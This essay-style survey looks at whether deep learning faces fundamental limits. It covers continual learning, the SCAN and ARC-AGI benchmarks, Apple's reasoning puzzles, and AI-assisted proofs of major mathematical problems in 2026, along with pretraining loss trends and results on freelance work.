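A model's weights stay fixed after release, so what it learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends unless something outside the network saves it. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that AI companies have in effect outsourced learning to their engineers, who collect new data and train a new model when the old one is no longer suitable. Like Landgrebe and Smith, they argue that collecting more data in advance will not solve this, because the world keeps changing.

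Continuing to train a network on new tasks can make it forget what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then taught it to add two. As it learned to add two, it quickly forgot how to add one, because the same weights stored both skills and each adjustment for the new sums disrupted the old sums. Networks that train on one task after another for long enough can also lose their ability to learn anything new.

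Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks both problems can be solved. His method, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that it always has fresh capacity. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" but says LLMs amount to only about a quarter of intelligence. Dupoux and colleagues propose a larger redesign, not yet built, with one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides when to use each. An outer process modelled on evolution would find good starting points for all three.

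Sutskever thinks continual learning should change the goal. He said a human being is not an AGI by the usual definition, because no person starts out knowing how to do every job. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that his company, SSI, might be close to its first release. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) connected this with a rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, but its source said the rumour was unverified, and SSI had published no research.

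The systems people use in 2026 mostly work around the problem by storing information outside the model, which itself retains nothing from one session to the next. ChatGPT can save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Programming agents keep notes about a project and read them before they start work. A model can also search old documents, or summarise a long session so that it can continue. Developers also release a new model every few months, and may have trained it on what users did with the last one.

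It is unclear how much an AI system can learn by keeping notes instead of changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra's weights stayed fixed throughout its puzzle-game tests, and it scored far higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning as well as its own notes than when it had only the notes. Fast learning within a task evidently does not require changing the weights, but a model loses a lot of useful information when it has to decide what to write down. Games are also short. A person who has done a job for a year has thousands of small habits and judgements that they could not write down, and there is no comparable evidence that an AI system can accumulate those.

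Some of the obstacles are not scientific. Engineers can already add a small set of extra weights to a model and train only those, which leaves the model's original skills largely intact. Doing that separately for every customer would be expensive, and customers would be using models that the company had not tested. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. They taught it to be racist, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

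## Controlled tests of reasoning and generalisation

If neural networks only match patterns, they should do well on problems that resemble their training data and badly on problems that follow the same rules but look different. Everyday use of a chatbot cannot settle this, because hardly anyone outside the company that built it knows what its training data contains. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they choose the training data, keep the test questions secret, or disguise a familiar problem.

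### Translating commands into actions

Anyone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the verb "jump" can immediately understand "jump twice", but Marcus's argument about variables implies that a neural network might not. In 2018 Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at New York University, and Marco Baroni, a linguist at Facebook's AI laboratory, tested this with SCAN, a set of about 21,000 commands that a network must translate into actions. For example, the correct translation of "walk twice and jump left" is WALK WALK LTURN JUMP.

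Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language before the transformer, on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest. The networks got more than 99% right. In a second test, the training set contained "jump" only by itself, along with all kinds of commands for the other verbs. The best network then got 1.2% right on longer commands containing "jump". In another test, after training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got about 21% right on commands that needed 24 or more.

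In 2023 the same two researchers reported that a standard transformer could pass the "jump" test with less than 1% error if they trained it differently. They gave it many small exercises, each with new meanings for the words and a few translated commands to show what those meanings were. Memorising a word's meaning didn't help, so the network could improve only by learning to work out meanings from examples and combine them. It did about as well as human volunteers on a similar test with invented words such as "dax" and "wif", but it still failed on commands with longer translations than any it had practised.

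Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already found a way round the length problem in 2022. They gave an OpenAI language model 14 examples of how to split a command into parts and translate the parts in turn. The model then got at least 99% of SCAN right, including the long commands. It may have seen SCAN in training, since the test had been on the web for years. But it had not simply memorised the answers, because it got only 16% right with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

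Lake and Baroni's network learned the skill they were testing without the built-in symbols that Marcus wants to add, although a sceptic can object that they designed its exercises to teach exactly that skill, and that children need no such programme.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. He tried to make practice useless by giving every puzzle its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. In one easy puzzle, each grid is three-by-three, with one grey cell in each row. The whole row turns red if the grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle, and green if it is on the right. People see the colours, while language models usually get rows of digits in which 2 stands for red, 3 for green, and so on.

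The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs did worse. By Chollet's account, their score rose from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, after four years of scaling. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, solved 76% at a low compute setting and 88% at a high one. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cites an estimate of close to $5,000 per puzzle for the higher score. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people average 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

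ARC Prize released a second version of its test in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. Reasoning models at first scored in the low single digits. The winner of that year's contest, which limited how much computing entries could use, scored 24%. But within a year of the test's release, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had closed most of the gap.

The third version, from March 2026, consists of the puzzle games that GPT-6 Astra mastered six months later. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on it, explains the scoring. For each level a player completes, the score is roughly

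$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a typical successful person took}}{\text{actions the player took}}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1% for that level, and later levels count for more than early ones. In a game with five levels, a player who finished only the first, as efficiently as a person, would score about 7%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when ARC-AGI-3 was released, scored 0.5%, so it made almost no progress. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

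| Version | Typical time for a person | Early AI score | Later AI score | Cost of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 30 seconds a puzzle | about 20% (2020) | 96% (February 2026) | about $7 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 5 minutes a puzzle | 24% (2025 contest) | 84.6% (February 2026) | about $14 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | a few minutes for most games | 0.5% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) | about $340 a game |

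People are still much cheaper at the games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished it.

### Whether the versions measure one missing ability

The foundation says that every version of the benchmark measures learning efficiency, but it picks tasks that people can do and models can't. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between the two "definitionally a moving target". Because the tasks are chosen this way, a low score at launch is expected and is only weak evidence about whether models lack some general ability.

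Progress after the launch is more informative. The first version identified something that LLMs lacked, because a new training method raised scores after years of scaling had barely helped. According to the foundation, even the models of March 2026 do poorly on it when they must answer without reasoning first. The second version seems to have measured more of the same ability, since reasoning models mastered it by getting better at reasoning. The third also requires a player to explore and work out the goal, and models again began near zero. It is unclear whether Astra needed another new idea to master it.

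ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. It has since acknowledged that this was wrong, at least for the best models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. A fourth version of its benchmark may well expose another gap, but so far each gap has closed faster than the one before. The first took about five years to close, the second about one year and the third about six months.

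Some of that progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although its instructions did not specify which colour each digit stood for. The foundation concludes that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that the secret ones no longer differ much from the training data.

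### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models have a more basic limit. The team used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

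Shojaee and colleagues asked models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to write out every move, 25 times at each puzzle size, and checked the moves with a simulator. On small puzzles, ordinary LLMs did at least as well as the reasoning versions of the same models. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at about eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models reasoned for less time, though they were well below their output limits. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

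Critics replied that the test had measured how much a model can write. If each move takes about ten tokens, 12 disks need 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need 82,000, but the limit was 64,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models easily solved 15 disks when they could write a program that prints the moves. The program took under 5,000 tokens. The objection holds for the largest puzzles but not for eight disks, which need only about 2,500 tokens. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

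Small errors that add up explain the failures at eight or ten disks better. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time. Its chance of a perfect solution is then

$$0.999^{\,2^n-1}$$

A model that gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 97% of the time with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, even though it is equally good at each move throughout. Real models were less regular. Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve. Models can also fail to notice their mistakes. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small open model made an illegal move on its 23rd turn with seven disks, carried on, and after 63 moves reported that it had solved the puzzle, which takes at least 127.

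Apple's team made a more obvious mistake with the River Crossing puzzle by including cases that have no solution and counting them as failures of the models. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for six or more pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. When given only solvable river crossings, reasoning models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer does not fully explain their difficulty.

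In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the IT company Cognizant removed the errors by giving a small OpenAI model the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and asking it for one move at a time. They repeated each question until one answer was clearly ahead. The model solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A model that fails at long puzzles may therefore still be able to follow the method for solving them. The test did not show whether the model could have found the method itself, because the researchers supplied it.

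Newer models can often write such software themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during its puzzle games, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

### Disguising familiar problems

Researchers can also tell reasoning from memory by taking a problem that models can solve and changing something that should not affect the answer. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with school arithmetic. In one problem a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the researchers added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. When problems included irrelevant details like this, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from about 95% to 77%, and that of the worst-affected model fell by about 65 percentage points.

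In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on puzzles about strings of letters. If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? Most people answer "ijkm". The researchers then made up alphabets that had some letters out of order or symbols in place of letters, and printed the alphabet above each puzzle. On the simple puzzles, people did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. The models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabet, so they had understood the instructions. But Taylor Webb and colleagues, whose earlier findings Lewis and Mitchell were checking, replied that the new puzzles required exact counting along a list, a known weakness of LLMs. A version of GPT-4 that could run code to do the counting did about as well as people.

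Those models are long out of date, but disguising problems has also lowered the scores of newer ones. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3, and gave them to GPT-5.2. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the second. The choice of symbols is arbitrary, so part of the model's success must have depended on the usual digits, though most of its success on the first version did not.

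The most demanding test of this kind came out in September 2026. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, check whether a model that can complete an ARC puzzle can use the same rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new examples follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it

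Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, completed 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time.

These figures are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The team mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort and did not test GPT-6 Astra. No one gave people the five tests either. The team only checked that at least one colleague could complete each new puzzle in the ordinary way. Beger and colleagues also emphasise their finding that models' answers contradict the models' own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another question wrong, its answer usually disagreed with the program. But a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program,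 and the model had no access to its program because each question came in a separate session.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it ten more times with fresh examples. It failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles, which suggests that it did not firmly grasp the rules.

### Right answers from shortcuts and wrong answers from the format

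Mitchell (2026) argues in *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* that accuracy is not enough to judge an AI system. Researchers should also find out whether it still succeeds when the task changes, and how it arrives at its answers. In the earlier essay, Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed if it could not see the questioner's face, or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans could not do arithmetic, but got the right answers by tapping until the questioner's expression changed slightly.

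Beger and colleagues looked for something similar in AI models, using 480 puzzles in the style of ARC, each about a simple idea such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to complete each grid and state the rule. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common digits, put them in order and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of which digits happened to stand for which colours.

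o3 completed 76% of the grids, and people completed 73%. But for about 27% of o3's correct grids, the rule it gave was wrong or relied on an accidental pattern like Claude's, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they saw colours and had no digits to mislead them. Also, a rule that fits every example is not wrong just because the designer intended a different one, but it is more likely to fail when the format changes. GPT-5.2's scores, for example, fell when symbols replaced the digits.

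The same study found that scores could also understate the models' abstract reasoning. When the models got the puzzles as pictures, o3 completed only 29% of the grids but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini completed 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. A common error was misjudging the size of the grid.

### From one model to a whole method

A failed test shows that a particular model failed under particular conditions, and those conditions can greatly affect the result. Astra's scores on the puzzle games depended heavily on whether it could keep its earlier reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one of the public games by itself but 97.1% with software that researchers had written to guide it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

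A critic who concludes from such a failure that deep learning cannot do something needs a reason to think that every network trained in a similar way will fail for the same cause. One bad score is weak evidence of that, but a long run of them is better. The years in which bigger LLMs made almost no progress on ARC are the strongest support these experiments give to the insufficiency claim. They support only the narrow claim that scaling alone is insufficient, because results from before anyone had trained a reasoning model could not show how well one would do. Likewise, the SCAN results of 2018 could not show what a different training method would achieve.

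A single network that reliably does a task without using a shortcut disproves the claim that no network can do it. Failures can't prove that claim, however many there are, because the next network might succeed. Optimists can therefore easily dismiss every failure as temporary. Before a new model appears, critics can respond by naming a test they predict it will fail and saying what they would conclude if it passed.

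## What frontier systems have achieved in mathematics, science and paid work

Some critics said in advance what they expected AI to fail at. In May 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks that Marcus thought no AI would manage by 2029. One was writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Another was turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Both tasks are also in Marcus's later bet with Brundage.

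In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that LLMs would fail at long tasks because small errors build up, which may also explain their failures on the Tower of Hanoi. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that LLMs generating answers one token at a time were doomed.

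In 2021, Bender and three co-authors objected to LLMs on other grounds, calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" that was "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". On that view, an original proof from an LLM would be a fluke.

People friendlier to AI also underestimated what it would achieve. In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, praised GPT-5's help with a proof but said AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single AI result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough". In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

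That was accurate at the time. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that it made progress on a related problem, raising the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The full proof came three months later.

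| Date in 2026 | Who announced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | OpenAI | Counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart |
| August 10 | Anthropic | The 67.2% bound for the Riemann hypothesis |
| September 8 | OpenAI | A smooth outside force can drive a fluid, as the standard equations describe it, to infinite speed |
| October 6 | OpenAI | 372 results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture |
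| November 20 | Levent Alpöge, with Claude | The Riemann hypothesis |
| November 20 | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a lot of AI help | The equations allow infinite speeds even without an outside force |
| November 23 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem |

Quanta Magazine described the Erdős result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. It used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved on it substantially within weeks. Specialists had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the two companies released their proofs on the same day and that Anthropic's gives the stronger bound.

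### The unique games proof

The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables. Suppose every variable is a digit from 0 to 9, and a typical rule is "*x* is 3 more than *y*, starting again at 0 after 9". Once you know *y*, only one value of *x* fits. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy. You guess one digit, follow the rules from variable to variable, and try another digit if you reach a contradiction. This method breaks down as soon as a few of the rules conflict. The conjecture is that for any small ε, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

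- at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold together
- at most a fraction ε of them can

With ε at 1%, the task is to distinguish a puzzle that is 99% solvable from one that is 1% solvable. The task matters because many practical problems are linked to it. For example, an algorithm from the 1990s divides a network into two groups and guarantees at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links between them. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

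Proofs in this field often depend on a code, a way of spreading one value over a long string of bits so that someone can catch a false claim by reading only a few of them. The best known is the long code, which records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. A digit from 0 to 9 has 2¹⁰ such questions, so encoding it takes 1,024 bits.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years. After a first look, she wrote that OpenAI's proof recursively constructs "a completely new bizarre code" instead of using the long code or the later short code. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. Moshkovitz was well placed to recognise a borrowed construction, so this is good evidence that the central idea was new, although nobody had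 yet understood the whole proof.

She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it had to combine statements from all over the paper.

People supplied the question and the general approach, and were still making progress themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer, an MIT professor and expert on the Unique Games conjecture, says he heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11. Three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

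### The Navier–Stokes results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, which tends to smooth the flow, and *f* is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

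The hard part of producing a blowup is keeping the force *f* smooth. If any force were allowed, you could write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over *f*, but *f* would normally become infinite too. To keep *f* smooth, you have to find a flow whose fastest-growing terms cancel precisely enough. The rules of the million-dollar Millennium Prize accept a blowup with a smooth force as a solution.

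OpenAI found a Navier–Stokes blowup using about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups with outside forces. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had extended that work with the help of LLMs. They announced blowups for three related sets of equations hours before OpenAI published its result. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a September post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, discusses their work and says mathematicians already widely expected a Navier–Stokes blowup to be possible.

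Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. The agents were following a method that people had already outlined if Buckmaster is right, or found it from the published literature if OpenAI is. Either way, they completed a long technical argument that the specialists had not finished, which is different from inventing a new approach to the problem.

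On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Tao (2026) describes both proofs in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Experts working closely with AI produced these results, so they are better evidence that AI can greatly speed up a good mathematician than that it can replace one.

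### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and they have a good estimate of it called Li(x). The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, for some constant C and all large enough x,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The estimate is too high by 38,263, well under one million, the square root of a trillion.

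Alpöge's proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, counting repetitions. If such a polynomial has a root repeated *m* times at every solution you want to count, there can be at most *d*/*m* solutions. Repeated roots involve derivatives, though, and it is hard to find anything like a derivative for whole numbers.

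Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that already appeared together in a toy version of the problem, and identified the right setting for the full problem. This led them to try chaining together theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating one repetition of a root. Claude then proposed a chain whose length was the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He said there were tens of such moments, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

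This is the clearest description of an AI system contributing ideas to a famous proof, but it comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, and no one else was there to confirm how the work was divided. The proof can be checked without relying on that account, because it is written as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day, and that it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

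LeCun's formula did not rule out the proof because it assumes that errors are never corrected. Under that assumption, if each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all 17.4 million lines right would be about one in 36 million. But the checker shows which line failed, so the model can try again. Reasoning models can also detect some of their own mistakes without outside help.

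AI systems have improved similarly at long programming tasks. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an expert an hour. As of late 2026, models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

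AI companies could be trying hundreds of famous problems and announcing only the ones that turn out to be easy. This worry is reasonable for the 372 results, since OpenAI presumably failed at other problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that it does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance for decades as the problem to watch.

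### Proofs that people do not yet understand

De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have given nobody any insight. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann result, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that even Alpöge admits the code is full of rubbish, though it passes the checks.

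They are right that mathematicians want more than a certificate. If explaining a result is part of a mathematician's job, these systems have done only part of it. But the complaint is about what people have gained so far, and it doesn't show that the systems lacked new ideas. Human experts have also now worked through AI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which keeps the zeros within 3/8 of the line, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called that proof's implications "staggering".

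### A test in theoretical physics

Famous proofs show what AI can do at its best, while *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) measured its performance on work closer to everyday research. The study gave GPT-6 Astra 50 calculations from theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers first looked wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

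Nobody had published the calculations, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The test shows that Astra can do well-defined calculations once someone has chosen them, but physicists also spend much of their time deciding which calculations are worth doing and whether the results mean anything.

### Pretraining losses and the claim that scaling has stalled

Another sceptical prediction was that the gains from scaling would run out. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In December 2024 Sutskever told a conference that "pre-training" (the text-prediction stage of training) "as we know it will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to train on.

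Outsiders could not check this directly until Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining losses. Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. The loss measures how surprised a model is by text it has never seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigned in advance to the *i*th piece of text. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each 90% has a loss of 0.11. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

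*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times faster. If the loss figures are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the right piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

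The usual scaling laws predict the opposite, because the part of the loss that more computing can remove shrinks by a fixed percentage each time computing power doubles. If that part starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% a year, it falls by 0.1 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.081 in the third. So on this kind of graph, progress should appear to slow even when scaling is working, and the line should be flat if scaling has stalled. A sharp acceleration means that OpenAI has found better training methods, increased its computing power much faster than before, or both. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the AI researcher Raschka takes the data as rare confirmation from inside a closed company that pretraining still works.

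The change may look sudden for a less dramatic reason. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the LessWrong forum, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, the research and unused computing power from that period produced gains all at once. If so, the sceptics noticed a real slowdown at OpenAI but mistook an engineering problem for a limit of the method. The old trend would also be unusually flat, which makes the new one look steeper.

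Two capability indices show no break matching the acceleration in the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs. The loss figures cover only code from one company, so they may not reflect progress on other kinds of text. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives a curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. Kaplan stresses that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning after pretraining.

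That omission can matter a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, the reasoning model that did so well on the first ARC puzzles. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### Paid work, and tasks that a computer cannot mark

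Frontier systems have achieved less in ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a product, animating a video or drawing up architectural plans. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. An agent succeeded if people judged its work to be at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

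In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months hardly suggests that the method has stopped producing gains. But the best model still fails on most projects, and Astra, which got 98% of the physics calculations right, fails on about four in five. A second professional would not always match the first one's work, so human level on this index is probably below 100%, but it should be far above 21%.

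Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable results and open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

There are two good reasons why checking matters so much. Reinforcement learning needs to know which attempts succeeded, and Lean can tell it millions of times a day, cheaply and without being fooled by a confident tone. A client's opinion of an animated video is slow to get and expensive, and another client might disagree. Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If it makes 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

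$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A proof checker will identify a successful result among thousands of plausible failures, but without one, somebody has to find it. There is some evidence of this difference even within mathematics. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

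It is unclear whether the gap will last. Success on the freelance projects rose very quickly even though they are open-ended. Engineers can also make some vague tasks checkable, for instance by testing whether a website's buttons work or whether a building's doors line up with its corridors. These tests don't cover taste or an understanding of what the client wanted.

### Whether these systems are the new idea

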